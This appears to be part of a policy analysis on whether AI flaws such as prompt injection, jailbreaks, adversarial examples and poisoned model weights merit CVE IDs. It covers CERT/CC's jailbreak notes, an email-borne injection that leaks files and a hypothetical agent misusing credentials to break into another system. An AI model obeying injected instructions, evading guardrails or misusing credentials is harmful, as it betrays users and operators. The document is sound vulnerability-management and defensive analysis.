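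The rules are also meant to favour the finder when there is real doubt. If a CNA cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, clause 4.4.3 recommends that it "err on the side of assignment". The stated purpose is to let people identify and discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus develops about such issues, clause 4.4.4 obliges the program to consider changing its rules. However, these clauses do little to help against a confident supplier, because a CNA without doubts has no reason to use them.

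### Three of the test reports

The library that runs hostile code plainly meets the definition and gets an ID. The doctored model file does not get one, because the program does not count ordinary malicious code as a vulnerability. All products that contain the library share that ID.

Documentation that tells people never to open a model file from a stranger gives a supplier only a weak objection, unless the user had to switch off a protection first. Under the 2026 revision, a CNA may decline to treat a default setting as a vulnerability if the setting is consistently well documented and widely known. But CNAs should accept defaults that enable direct exploitation, and opening a file is about the most ordinary thing a user can do with it.

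The biased screening model does not get an ID, even if it wrongly rejects thousands of people, because nobody exploits it and the policy it violates is about fair treatment rather than security. CNAs also should not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available, which would count against a model that the employer built for its own use and never released. The program would have a good reason to assign an ID if an applicant could get a top score by hiding instructions in a CV, because the applicant would be attacking the integrity of the ranking.

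The agent that breaks into another organisation's system is harder to classify. It fits the part of the definition about policy surprisingly well, since its behaviour led to a violation of the other organisation's security policy. The part about harm is a problem because it requires a weakness that someone can exploit, and nobody exploited anything. A break-in is also an event, whereas a CVE Record describes a lasting condition in a product. Whatever let the agent reach the credentials is a better candidate for a CVE ID. If the product gives agents access to every password on a machine by default, and few users would expect that, a CNA should probably treat the default as a vulnerability. The record would then describe the default setting and leave out the agent's decision to use the passwords.

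### The email that leaks files

There is a strong case for giving the leaking assistant an ID. An outsider obtains documents they had no right to see, so the leak meets the harm half of the definition and has an obvious security impact. There is also a precedent from February 2025, when a record appeared for GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the record as CVE-2024-3303. Its weakness type is CWE-1427, which covers failures to neutralise input before it goes into a language model's prompt. The record gives the affected versions, so a scanner can handle it the same way as the React bug.

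The best opposing argument is that a model that obeys instructions in the stranger's email has arguably worked as designed, because it is built to follow instructions in text and receives the user's request and the email as a single stream. The supplier may have added a filter for suspicious emails, but such filters are inherently imperfect, and an attacker who rewords the email has only got past the filter. On this view, assigning an ID to every successful wording would be as pointless as assigning one to every new computer virus.

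This argument is right about the wordings, but it isn't a reason to reject the report. The application's designers chose to let a model that reads strangers' emails also send files out of the company, and they could have required the user's approval first. That choice is part of a product, affects security, and can be fixed. The people working on the question at the CVE Program seem to have made a similar distinction early on. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, they separated prompt injections that amount to bypassing detection from those that cause a classic weakness, such as the exposure of personal data. Only the second kind would generally qualify.

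The number of IDs is less certain. Clause 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. Each insecure product must get its own ID if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and a single ID must cover them all if there is not. For prompt injection, the answer depends on whether anyone can build a secure email assistant on top of a model that may obey its input. Anyone who thinks this is impossible would have to support one ID for all prompt injection, and a scanner that used it would flag every assistant on the market. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate IDs, which is also more useful in practice because customers can act on a warning about one assistant and its excessive permissions.

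Suppose the supplier blocks the original email, and a week later a researcher finds another wording that works. A CNA may treat what the incomplete fix left behind as a new vulnerability, or it may apply clause 4.1.6 and call the second email a bypass. Calling it a bypass is tempting if the supplier only added a filter, but the supplier would then receive one ID for a weakness it never removed.

### The prompt that defeats several companies' guardrails

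Those who want the jailbreak to get an ID have to rely on the policy half of the definition. A jailbreak gets round rules that the developers have stated openly. Under the CVE Program's rules on physical attacks, being able to take a device apart does not normally count as a vulnerability. But a CNA should accept a report that an attacker can bypass a specific defence the supplier has added, such as deleting the user's data after repeated failed logins. A guardrail is also a specific defence, and developers advertise it.

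They can add that an ID is a modest request. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued at the July 2026 forum that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, and that a growing catalogue is no cause for panic. A shared name would help four companies and a coordinator work out whether they had all received the same jailbreak.

The opposing case is that the user hasn't broken into anything. They had permission to talk to the model and received some text, so they gained no further access and stole no data. NVIDIA argues that CVE IDs exist to help developers and security teams track and repair exploitable software components, and that AI models don't fit this purpose, with a possible exception for models that someone deliberately sabotaged during training. If a hospital's scanner reported that a chatbot could be persuaded to misbehave, the hospital would have no update to install.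 Clause 4.1.6 also seems to describe guardrails closely, since no developer claims that its guardrails are perfect.

Supporters can reply to the last point that a model's trained habit of refusing is arguably not a detection technique, although a separate program that checks messages for forbidden topics is one. They could also invoke the exception for a "fundamentally ineffective" technique if the jailbreak works on nearly every forbidden request. Oddly, this exception makes a guardrail that almost always fails more likely to count as having a vulnerability than one that fails less often. A prompt that works three times in a hundred would not qualify for the exception, even though a criminal could keep trying until it worked.

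On balance, the current rules favour refusing to count the jailbreak as a vulnerability, slightly more than they did before August 2026. A CNA could still defend a decision to accept it, and clause 4.1.1 would then encourage everybody else to respect that decision. Competing models don't share code, so each company's model would need its own ID, and any company that is a CNA for its own products would decide first whether to assign one. One company could therefore assign an ID for a prompt that another treats as an ordinary complaint.

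### The AI Working Group and its playbook

The CVE Program recognized early that it was unclear how its rules applied to AI. After a vulnerability conference in 2024, some participants held a few extra meetings on the subject, which grew into a regular group. By August the group had published a blog post and was on the calendar, but it had no official standing. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024), board members pointed out that they were supposed to vote on new working groups. Someone then set out to draft a charter.

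The group was then considering four topics. Ordinary vulnerabilities in AI products seemed straightforward. The members were less sure whether poor output could warrant a CVE ID, or whether it mattered that someone had used a model trained on medical conditions for business. They also wondered how to describe the affected version of a service that changes every day. The questions about poor output and misapplied models are close to the case of the screening model, so in 2024 the group had not yet ruled out such failures.

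By December the group had 30 members, and one board member was pressing for a decision. The worry was that outside organisations would define the scope of AI vulnerabilities if the program didn't. The group asked its members which cases they would assign CVE IDs to, and the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025). The members had volunteered to spend months on the question, so the hundreds of other CNAs are unlikely to have agreed any more than they did.

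A second blog post followed in February 2025, and the group moved on to a "playbook" for deciding AI cases. According to the CVE Program, the group planned to review a first draft on 12 May, along with a proposal for AI tags on CVE Records. In late June, it was expecting the first draft on 7 July.

On 1 October 2025, the board discussed a draft for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft covered problems such as prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications built around models rather than in the models themselves. Board members wanted more precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. They had not decided whether to publish the result as a white paper or a blog post.

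The program appears not to have published the playbook in either form by December 2026. The draft's emphasis on applications suggests that it would have supported an ID for the leaking email assistant and offered less support for one for the jailbreak, but the minutes don't record a ruling on either. The August 2026 rules have tags for disputed records, hosted services and unsupported products, but none for AI. For now, a CNA with a difficult AI report relies on the general rules and its own judgment, and is advised to consult others about unusual cases.

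### How many records concern AI

The lack of an AI tag makes it hard to find out how CNAs have used their discretion. To get around this, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used language models to sort about 128,000 CVE Records from 2021 to 2025 into three classes: "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" (traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI products depend on) and "Adversarial AI" (attacks directed at the AI itself). The system had an "actor-critic" design, in which one component proposes an answer and another criticises it. It then matched the adversarial records to attack types in a NIST taxonomy published in 2025.

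| Class | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI Supply Chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| Both together | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Two-thirds of the AI records therefore concern familiar kinds of bugs, like the one in PyTorch. This is consistent with the working group's view that most problems lie outside the model. The two classifications differ slightly, however, because a record can describe an attack on a model and still attribute the flaw to the application, as GitLab's does. Maugeri found that CNAs have disclosed more problems with adversarial implications since 2024, but that some attack types in NIST's taxonomy remain underrepresented.

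The smaller counts are less certain because 98% of the records have nothing to do with AI, and even a very good classifier can mislabel enough of them to distort the results. If it wrongly labelled one in 200 of these records as adversarial, it would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as Maugeri found in the whole class. CVE Records are also short, and Maugeri recommends that future studies use the suppliers' full advisories and more capable models.

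A low count could mean that researchers report few adversarial problems, or that CNAs reject many of their reports. Maugeri's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because rejected reports usually leave no CVE Record.

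## Can a trained model itself be vulnerable?

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, about gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. Gradient descent changes a network's weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence the items that a network trained this way classifies can make it misclassify them, often with a wrong label the attacker chooses.

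The note gives three examples. An attacker can alter an audio clip so that speech recognition software transcribes it as a sentence the attacker chose. Someone wearing specially made glasses frames can pass for another person in a face recognition system. In March 2019, testers put stickers on a closed road and made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

A toy model shows how small changes can have such large effects. Suppose it classifies a picture by taking 150,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, multiplying each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adding up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total. Hardly anyone would notice the change, but the total rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 15. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.04. Real networks are more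 complicated, but an attacker can work out how to change the picture using the same calculation that developers use to work out how to change the weights.

### An affected product with no supplier

CERT/CC also stated the problem formally. Training produces a network that gives an input x the label y. The attacker looks for another input, x′, that differs from x by less than some amount ε and gets a different label, y′. Such an input can exist for an ε small enough to matter, though not for every ε, because a network's output changes gradually and a small enough change to x won't change the label. CERT/CC estimated that finding x′ takes anywhere from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers.

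The note identified the algorithm itself as vulnerable. CERT/CC notified no suppliers and listed none because it was not describing a specific instance of the problem. Compiling a list would also have been difficult, since suppliers tend not to say which algorithms they use. CERT/CC left the severity score blank and assigned no CVE ID.

CERT/CC knew of no "specific practical solution". It recommended adversarial training, in which the developer adds doctored examples to the training data. This makes attacks much harder but does not rule them out. It also recommended surrounding the model with other protections, as with any software. It warned that cleaning inputs before they reach the model does not work against an attacker who knows about it.

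### What if machine-learning flaws got CVE IDs?

Later that year, three of the note's four authors took the question further by asking what would happen if machine-learning flaws got CVE IDs (Spring, Galyardt et al., 2020, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*).

Spring and colleagues considered assigning a CVE ID either to an algorithm, such as gradient descent, or to a trained model, which is a file with a definite version that people may go on using for years. In their example of a model flaw, researchers had designed a printed T-shirt pattern that stopped two popular object detectors from recognising the wearer as a person. Spring and colleagues called the imaginary record "CVE-tee".

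Finding flaws would be the easy part, because academics had published more than 1,900 papers on attacks of this kind since 2014. These academics would all count as vulnerability researchers.

Problems would start when analysts score a new report. Analysts using CVSS assume a reasonable worst case, and an algorithm can run in anything from a photo album to a car. Spring and colleagues used CVSS to score VU#425163. In plausible cases, an attacker can automate the attack over a network, without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The damage can spread from the model to the system around it, and if that system is a car, it may crash. The flaw scored 10.0, the same as the React bug. The researchers suspected that CVSS was at fault, and expected most flaws in trained models to score above 9 as well.

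During analysis, a security team would have to find out which of its products contain the flawed algorithm or model. Some suppliers might refuse to say, citing intellectual property. The team would also have to look for copies. For example, Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors that the T-shirt fooled, dates from 2015, and programmers have since rebuilt it for several frameworks.

A coordinator would then have nobody to notify. The researchers who found the flaw would probably wonder why anyone was assigning an ID to something they had known about for years, and some might stop sharing their models if they saw a CVE ID as a mark against them. Coordinated disclosure is the norm in security, but machine-learning researchers tend to publish attacks without warning anyone.

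The last stage is response, where the IDs might have no effect. A scanner can't look up an algorithm that the supplier has not disclosed, so the IDs might never match anything on a real machine. Or owners might learn which of their systems were vulnerable but have no fix to install. Spring and colleagues thought even that could be useful, because some owners would realise how many such systems they had adopted and reconsider whether they needed them.

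They also checked VU#425163 against the 2020 CVE rules and found that it seemed to qualify for a single CVE ID covering gradient descent itself, since nobody knew a secure way to train with the algorithm. But several people at CERT/CC, including some of the paper's authors, thought a category of weakness would suit it better, because gradient descent has no owner and many models never receive input from an attacker.

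There was also a practical objection to assigning IDs. Many organisations require staff to fix known vulnerabilities promptly, and in US government rules "known" usually means "listed in the NVD". An ID for gradient descent could therefore leave an agency in breach for as long as it used neural networks. The paper does not recommend for or against IDs.

### NVIDIA's case against CVE IDs for models

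NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025, firmly opposes assigning CVE IDs to models. NVIDIA argues that a model under attack is still performing inference, or computing an output from an input, as designed. It also argues that the weaknesses attackers use are common to all models, and that an ID for one of these weaknesses would not help anyone fix it. NVIDIA concludes that any ID should go to the framework that loads the model or the application that exposes it.

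O'Lincoln (2025) similarly argued in *Models and Systems*, a talk at the VulnCon security conference, that most exploitable AI vulnerabilities are in the systems around models. The CVE Program's AI working group leaned toward the same view.

NVIDIA has an interest in the answer because it publishes models, and few of them would ever have a CVE Record under its proposal. But NVIDIA also makes software for running models, and the proposal leaves it answerable for bugs in that software, so self-interest alone can't explain the proposal.

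NVIDIA bases its argument partly on a definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This is incomplete because it omits the half of the CVE Program's definition that covers violations of a security policy, which is the half that best fits a model.

### Does the model work as designed?

Nearly all software runs as written. The React server that ran a stranger's code was executing its program as written, and it was vulnerable because nobody wanted the program to do that. So "as designed" has to mean what the designers intended the software to do. NVIDIA seems to accept this, since one of its tests is whether the model has failed its "intended inference function".

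Some models have a clear job, such as unlocking a phone for its owner's face and rejecting everyone else's. If a mask unlocks the phone, the model has failed at that job even though it did every multiplication correctly. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as the security policy. Suppose a supplier promises that its lock will admit a stranger no more than once in a million attempts, and an attacker's mask works every time. The lock still meets that rate for ordinary strangers, but not for the attacker. The job of a general-purpose chatbot is much harder to state, so NVIDIA's premise is stronger there.

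There is also a precedent for giving an ID to something that works exactly as specified. MD5 is an algorithm that turns a file into a short fingerprint, and attackers learned to make different files with the same fingerprint. Every correct implementation of MD5 has this weakness, which is listed as CVE-2004-2761. However, gradient descent has no one responsible for it, unlike MD5's specification, which has a standards body.

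NVIDIA supports its premise with a comparison to SQL injection, a common attack on websites. A poorly written website inserts a visitor's input directly into a database query, so a visitor can type part of a query and change what the database does. In the "blind" form, the attacker extracts secrets one bit at a time. The database works properly throughout, and the flaw is in the website.

The comparison works well for applications that allow unlimited queries or reveal a model's exact scores, since their designers can change that. It works badly for the doctored picture, because a web programmer can reliably keep a visitor's text separate from the database query, but an application that classifies pictures has to give the model the picture. NVIDIA blames the application because it "does not detect or bound adversarial queries", but CERT/CC's warning about cleaning up inputs suggests that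 detection will often fail against a well-informed attacker.

Limiting the consequences is more promising. An application can require a second check before it opens a door, whatever the model outputs. Householder, who co-wrote the CERT/CC note, pointed out that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes were invented. Likewise, a model's misreading of a stop sign became dangerous only when cars began to rely on models to read signs. This is a good argument for including the deployed system in the record, but it doesn't show that the model is sound.

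### Is the weakness common to all models?

In *Position*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) agree with NVIDIA that weaknesses in AI are generally independent of the particular model, but they draw a different conclusion. They think CVE and CWE are insufficient in their current form, that nobody has settled who owns an AI vulnerability, and that an independent third party should oversee the reporting of AI security incidents.

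The premise is true of kinds of attack. But buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, are also a kind of flaw found in many sorts of software, and two browsers with buffer overflows get two IDs. NVIDIA sets a stricter standard, saying that an issue should be unique to one model. The CVE rules don't require uniqueness, and a single ID sometimes covers many products.

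NVIDIA could make a better argument, that retraining a detector to recognise people in one patterned T-shirt probably leaves it open to the next pattern, whereas repairing a browser's code removes its overflow. Spring and colleagues reported that every trained model was then vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every machine-learning product would have had an open CVE ID from the day of its release. They thought this might be a useful warning to take care. But a warning on every product wouldn't help buyers choose between them, and security teams would soon ignore it.

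### Would an ID help anyone?

An ID for gradient descent would have helped very little, because CERT/CC had only general advice to attach to it. An ID for the T-shirt attack would have been more useful. A company that uses one of the two detectors to spot intruders on its cameras could require everyone on the site to wear a uniform, or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. Spring and colleagues suggested both measures. Neither repairs the model, but a security team could carry them out, and it would first need to know that its detector was affected.

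Secrecy limits how often this would work. Bieringer and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot reproduce an AI vulnerability without access to the model or its data, which owners keep confidential. An ID is most useful for models that people download and run themselves, because they can compare their file with the one in the record.

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied whether the existing catalogues can cover flaws in models. In *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities*, presented at VulnCon, Kian and Ferguson (2025) compared these flaws with CVE, CWE and CVSS, and asked whether those could adapt or whether AI needed new frameworks. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) later examined each component of generative AI systems, from training data to user interface, and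 identified 31 classes of vulnerability.

Many of the 31 weaknesses are only partly patchable and can persist from one version of a model to the next. Alhajjar and colleagues advise treating some of them as structural risks, which owners have to manage with safeguards and monitoring. NVIDIA could cite that advice to support its position. But Alhajjar and colleagues still call these weaknesses vulnerabilities, and they want clear criteria for including them in the existing frameworks. Under their approach, a weakness without a complete fix can still be listed, though the lack of a fix affects how its owner should handle it.

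### The exception for poisoned weights

NVIDIA allows one possible exception. An attacker who gets malicious examples into a model's training data can plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. A poisoned image classifier might label road signs correctly except when they carry a certain sticker. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may deserve a CVE ID, because the poisoned weights are a discrete file that people can track. It adds that checking where data and models come from will often address the problem better.

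The exception makes practical sense because an owner who learns that a particular file is poisoned can delete it and go back to a clean version. Poisoning is also a serious concern. Alhajjar and colleagues found that vulnerabilities associated with training data posed a greater overall risk than those associated with any other component they examined.

But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. A classifier could have the same blind spot by accident, and the same sticker would put drivers in the same danger. Both models would be discrete files, and both would compute their outputs exactly as their weights determine. Intent is an odd basis for the distinction, since most vulnerabilities in ordinary software are unintentional. The real difference is that the poisoned model may have a clean earlier version, while the accidental blind spot may have come from the training method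 itself.

The CVE rules could also exclude some models that NVIDIA would accept. A model that an attacker builds and uploads as a trap resembles ordinary malicious code, which the CVE program does not count as a vulnerability. A reputable developer's model that someone else has poisoned is a better candidate for a CVE, because its users have a legitimate product that needs repair.

### A spam filter and a face lock

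Eleven days after CERT/CC published its note, a machine-learning product did get a CVE ID for a weakness of this general kind. Proofpoint's email filter recorded its model's spam scores in message headers. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could collect these scores, train a copycat model on them, and use the copy to work out how to write malicious emails that would score well.

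Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that every version of its Email Protection product was affected but rated the problem 3.7 out of 10, or low. The score shown in email headers was an intermediate one that the product did not use directly to block spam, and most customers also had a newer scoring engine that the attack did not work on. An attacker would have needed to see the headers, for example by writing to nonexistent addresses and reading the messages that bounced back. Proofpoint told customers to reject messages to such addresses at the outset and said they could also remove the scores from the headers.

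The case supports NVIDIA's view of where the record belongs. The ID went to the email product, which exposed its model's scores, one of the application faults NVIDIA describes. Proofpoint's advice was about settings and didn't involve a new model. The case also counts against the claim that an ID is useless for such attacks, because customers had something specific to do. But a scanner would have been a poor guide to whether they had done it, because the protection depended on a setting rather than a version number.

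Apple's Face ID is a stronger counterexample. *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) lists CVE-2019-8760, a flaw that could let a three-dimensional model built to look like a phone's owner unlock the phone. Apple says it addressed the problem by "improving Face ID machine learning models". This record also names a product, so NVIDIA could still say that the CVE ID belongs to the application. But Apple repaired the trained model, and customers got the repair in an ordinary update.

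Apple could do this because it owned the model, the model had one specific task, and Apple could send everyone a new version. None of this was true of VU#425163. A trained model can therefore be vulnerable in much the same sense as other software, and NVIDIA is right that an ID is usually more useful when it names the product around the model. But NVIDIA goes too far in treating every failure under attack as normal behaviour.

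### Listing a type of weakness instead

CERT/CC analysts who wanted a category for VU#425163 could use CWE-1039, which MITRE had added to its list of weakness types in March 2018. It covers products that use machine learning or a similar technique to recognise complex inputs, such as images or sound, but fail to detect or handle inputs an attacker has altered to cause a mistake.

Listing a type of weakness doesn't require a supplier, an affected version or a fix, so it avoids most of the objections to an ID for gradient descent and doesn't put anyone in breach of a rule about known vulnerabilities. The listing can also include advice for designers. MITRE suggests combining several models, handing over to a person when a model is unsure, and giving less detailed scores. Less detailed scores would have made Proofpoint's filter harder to copy.

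A CVE Record for a vulnerability in a particular product can cite this weakness type. GCVE's *CWE-1039* lists six records that do. One is CVE-2025-26644, which Microsoft issued in April 2025 because an attacker could use doctored input to fool Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system. The record gives exact version numbers for eleven Windows products. Another record concerns AiDex, where a logged-in user could manipulate the chatbot into listing other people's credentials. AiDex fixed this in version 1.7.

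Six records in eight years is very few, and inconsistent labelling may be part of the reason. NIST classified the Proofpoint record as CWE-697, "incorrect comparison", a much broader type under which MITRE places CWE-1039. MITRE tells people to use CWE-1039 only after careful review, because it is an abstract entry with no more specific types beneath it.

CWE-1039 does not cover the biased screening model, because the rejected applicants did not alter their applications to fool it. Spring and colleagues also left fairness out of their study, because people do not usually consider it a security question. But CWE-1039 does cover chatbots. MITRE gives the example of an attacker who writes complex prompts to "jailbreak" a chatbot, and says that such attacks are better known as prompt injection. This equates jailbreaking, which is an attack by the user, with prompt injection, which may be aimed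 at the user, although companies often treat the two very differently.

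## Jailbreaks and prompt injection, the two most disputed cases

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easy to confuse because both use text to get a model to break a rule, but they differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's policy to get a forbidden answer. In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user or the company operating the product by planting instructions in an email, web page or document that the model will read, and the user may never find out.

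The wording of a prompt alone doesn't show whether it was a jailbreak or a prompt injection. If a user types a carefully phrased request for malware and the model complies, that is a jailbreak. The same request becomes a prompt injection if a stranger hides it in an email and the user's assistant obeys it, because the assistant is then acting for the stranger. Whoever assesses the vulnerability report needs to know how the text reached the model and who benefited.

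In a mixed case, a user attacks the company that built the application. Applications usually give the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, and a customer may get a shop's chatbot to disclose or ignore them. Security specialists often call this "direct" prompt injection, as opposed to the "indirect" kind that arrives in an email or document. In direct injection the attacker is a user, as in a jailbreak, but the instructions belong to the company and may protect something it owns.

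### How a jailbreak became a vulnerability note

In November 2024, the AI researcher David Kuszmar found a way to get ChatGPT-4o to discuss subjects it normally refused, including malware and weapons. He tried to contact OpenAI directly and failed, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*, which cites the news site BleepingComputer. OpenAI's bug bounty excluded jailbreaks. Kuszmar then reported the jailbreak, known as "Time Bandit", to CERT/CC.

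CERT/CC published VU#733789, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, on 30 January 2025, 45 days after notifying OpenAI.

CERT/CC's staff reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt and displayed a message that the prompt violated the usage policies, then answered it anyway. One version of the jailbreak worked without an account.

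It is unclear how much OpenAI had fixed by then. CERT/CC wrote that the company had mitigated the vulnerability, and quoted a spokesperson who said OpenAI was making its models more robust against "exploits, including jailbreaks". But SC Media reported that BleepingComputer found Time Bandit still worked on the morning of publication. Both accounts can be true, since a mitigation may only reduce how often a jailbreak succeeds. Although CERT/CC quoted the spokesperson, its list of suppliers' responses includes no statement from OpenAI.

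### Eight services and one published reply

CERT/CC's second note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 25 April 2025), covers one jailbreak from Kuszmar and another from Jacob Liddle. Kuszmar's, named "Inception", affected eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Liddle's affected all of these except Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked on every affected service, and CERT/CC concluded that many popular AI systems share a systemic weakness. This real case closely resembles the test report about a prompt that defeats several companies' guardrails.

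CERT/CC described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own" but thought their breadth raised the risk. It was concerned that criminals could get help with weapons, drugs, phishing emails and malware. It also pointed out that criminals can use a legitimate service as cover. Someone who looks up the same material on a suspicious website may be easier to notice.

CERT/CC gave the companies different amounts of notice. It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, 50 days before publication. Meta had 38 days and X, which offered Grok, had 17. Microsoft has no entry, although Copilot is listed as an affected service. When products share a weakness but no code, the coordinator has to work out for itself which companies to approach, and it may well add some late.

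CERT/CC wrote that various suppliers had provided statements and altered their services, but its supplier entries include a statement only from DeepSeek. In the other six entries, CERT/CC reports receiving none. DeepSeek understood the report partly as a claim that its model had revealed internal parameters and its system prompt. It replied that the model had made these up, so no information had leaked. It considered the rest an ordinary jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture.

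In VU#667211, CERT/CC marked DeepSeek "Not Affected" by one of the two jailbreaks, but the description still listed its service as affected by both. DeepSeek also promised to keep improving its model's protection, which suggests the attack had worked. The status seems to record that DeepSeek rejected the label, so a customer who took it to mean that the jailbreak doesn't work on DeepSeek would probably be wrong. For the other six companies, the status is "Unknown". React's customers could look up which version was safe, but nobody could learn that about a chatbot from this note.

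Neither note lists a CVE ID. CERT/CC was therefore willing to call a jailbreak a vulnerability and spend weeks coordinating a response without adding it to the catalogue that scanners use. That was a reasonable compromise, because Kuszmar got the attention of a company that had not responded, seven companies received the second report, and hospital staff got no scanner alerts that they could not act on.

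### Is a guardrail a security policy?

A jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the policy-violation part of the CVE Program's definition only if the guardrail it bypasses enforces a *security* policy. CERT/CC avoided choosing between security and safety, and wrote that the jailbreaks it described bypass "security and safety guidelines".

Time Bandit is unusually good evidence for those who want to count guardrail bypasses as vulnerabilities. OpenAI had a written policy, and its system detected a violation and notified the user, but then delivered the answer anyway. If a website displayed "access denied" above the confidential page it was meant to hide, everybody would call that a vulnerability. Clause 4.1.6, which says that evading imperfect detection shouldn't count, doesn't rule out this example, because the detection worked and the step after it failed. But this argument doesn't extend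 to jailbreaks that go undetected, which are presumably more dangerous.

The history of the word also offers some support. People first "jailbroke" smartphones to install software that the manufacturer forbade. As with a chatbot, the attacker was the user and the policy was the manufacturer's, yet manufacturers still treated the underlying bugs as security vulnerabilities. They had a reason that is often missing with chatbots, because a stranger could use many of the same bugs to take over someone else's phone. A chatbot jailbreak gives a stranger no power over another user unless the stranger can also get text into that user's conversation, which makes it a case of prompt injection.

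The best argument against counting guardrails as security policies is that a security policy normally specifies who may do what to which asset, so an engineer can check whether a visitor had permission to open a file. A guardrail deals with kinds of content, and whether the content is acceptable often depends on the user's purpose, which the model cannot verify. A security researcher may want malware code to test an employer's defences, while a thief may want the same code to empty bank accounts. Two reviewers could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the user had broken the policy, which rarely happens with a stolen file.

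Guardrails may also be too unreliable to count as enforcement. The company Pillar Security estimated that jailbreak attempts succeed about 20% of the time and take 42 seconds on average, according to SC Media. If attempts were independent, a user who made ten would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, in about seven minutes. The estimate predates current models and averages over good and bad techniques, so the figure for a particular product today could be very different. But if it is anywhere near right, a guardrail mostly just delays a persistent user.

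Supporters can rightly answer that a badly enforced policy is still a policy. React's server also enforced its rules badly. But low reliability does reduce the value of each report. A developer that knows one attempt in five succeeds learns little from another success. It learns more from a technique that works on most forbidden requests or on eight companies' products.

It is probably most defensible to judge a jailbreak by the rule it breaks. A rule against helping anyone make a nerve agent is close enough to a security policy to be treated as one, while a rule against crude jokes is not. The nerve agent rule is explicit, applies to almost every user whatever their story, and protects people from a serious crime. Reasonable CNAs would still disagree about many requests where purpose matters, such as those for malware. A jailbreak that breaks every kind of rule should be judged by the most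 serious one.

### A weakness type for prompt injection

Prompt injection has had its own entry in MITRE's list of weakness types since November 2024. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry, and a working group on AI contributed comments. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, or CWE-1427, covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model can't tell the data from the developer's instructions. Its parent type is command injection, in which a program passes an outsider's text to another component that runs it as a command.

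Under this definition, the fault lies in how a product constructs its prompts. MITRE gives the example of a small application that uses a chatbot to explain the difference between two weakness types. The user supplies two ID numbers, and the application inserts them into a question for the chatbot. A user who types instructions after the second number can make the chatbot write a pirate poem. A few lines of code can fix this by accepting only text in the form of an ID number.

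Cleaning input works only when the input has a narrow format. An email can contain any text, so no simple rule separates an ordinary email from one that contains instructions for the model. MITRE rates cleaning input as highly effective against CWE-1427, but that rating is believable only for input like the ID numbers, not for emails.

Another of MITRE's examples is an assistant whose system prompt contains a secret token. MITRE first suggests telling the model never to reveal the token, and then suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether. The second suggestion is much better because it still works when somebody gets around that instruction.

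MITRE calls the consequences of prompt injection "entirely contextual". They range from a racial slur, if the application only displays text, to an attacker's code running on the machine, if the application executes what the model writes. HackerOne's definitions would make the slur a safety problem and the running code a security problem, even though the same weakness causes both. Whether an injection matters to a security team therefore depends mostly on what the application's designers connected to the model.

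In the entry's guidance, MITRE warns analysts that a different type might be needed for jailbreaking, and also for prompts that include material from untrusted third parties, as in indirect injection. That could exclude the email that makes an assistant leak files, the example many people would think of first. The entry is meant to leave out jailbreaking, but CWE-1039, MITRE's older type for machine-learning mistakes, treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as the same thing.

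CIRCL and GCVE both publish lists of the CVE Records that cite CWE-1427. CIRCL's had 29 records by mid-November 2026. At least some analysts ignore the warning about third parties. In October 2026, for example, the security company VulnCheck applied CWE-1427 to MoviePilot, a media program whose AI agent could pick up hostile instructions from web pages and run them as commands. If other analysts heed the warning, CIRCL's list omits an unknown number of indirect injections.

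### What the suppliers changed

A CVE Record usually names the product that needs an update, so it gives a good idea of where the supplier made the repair. For example, CVE-2024-3303 was a flaw in GitLab that exposed private discussions through prompt injection. GCVE lists GitLab's enterprise edition as the affected product and versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as free of the flaw. Customers had to update the platform and did not need a different language model.

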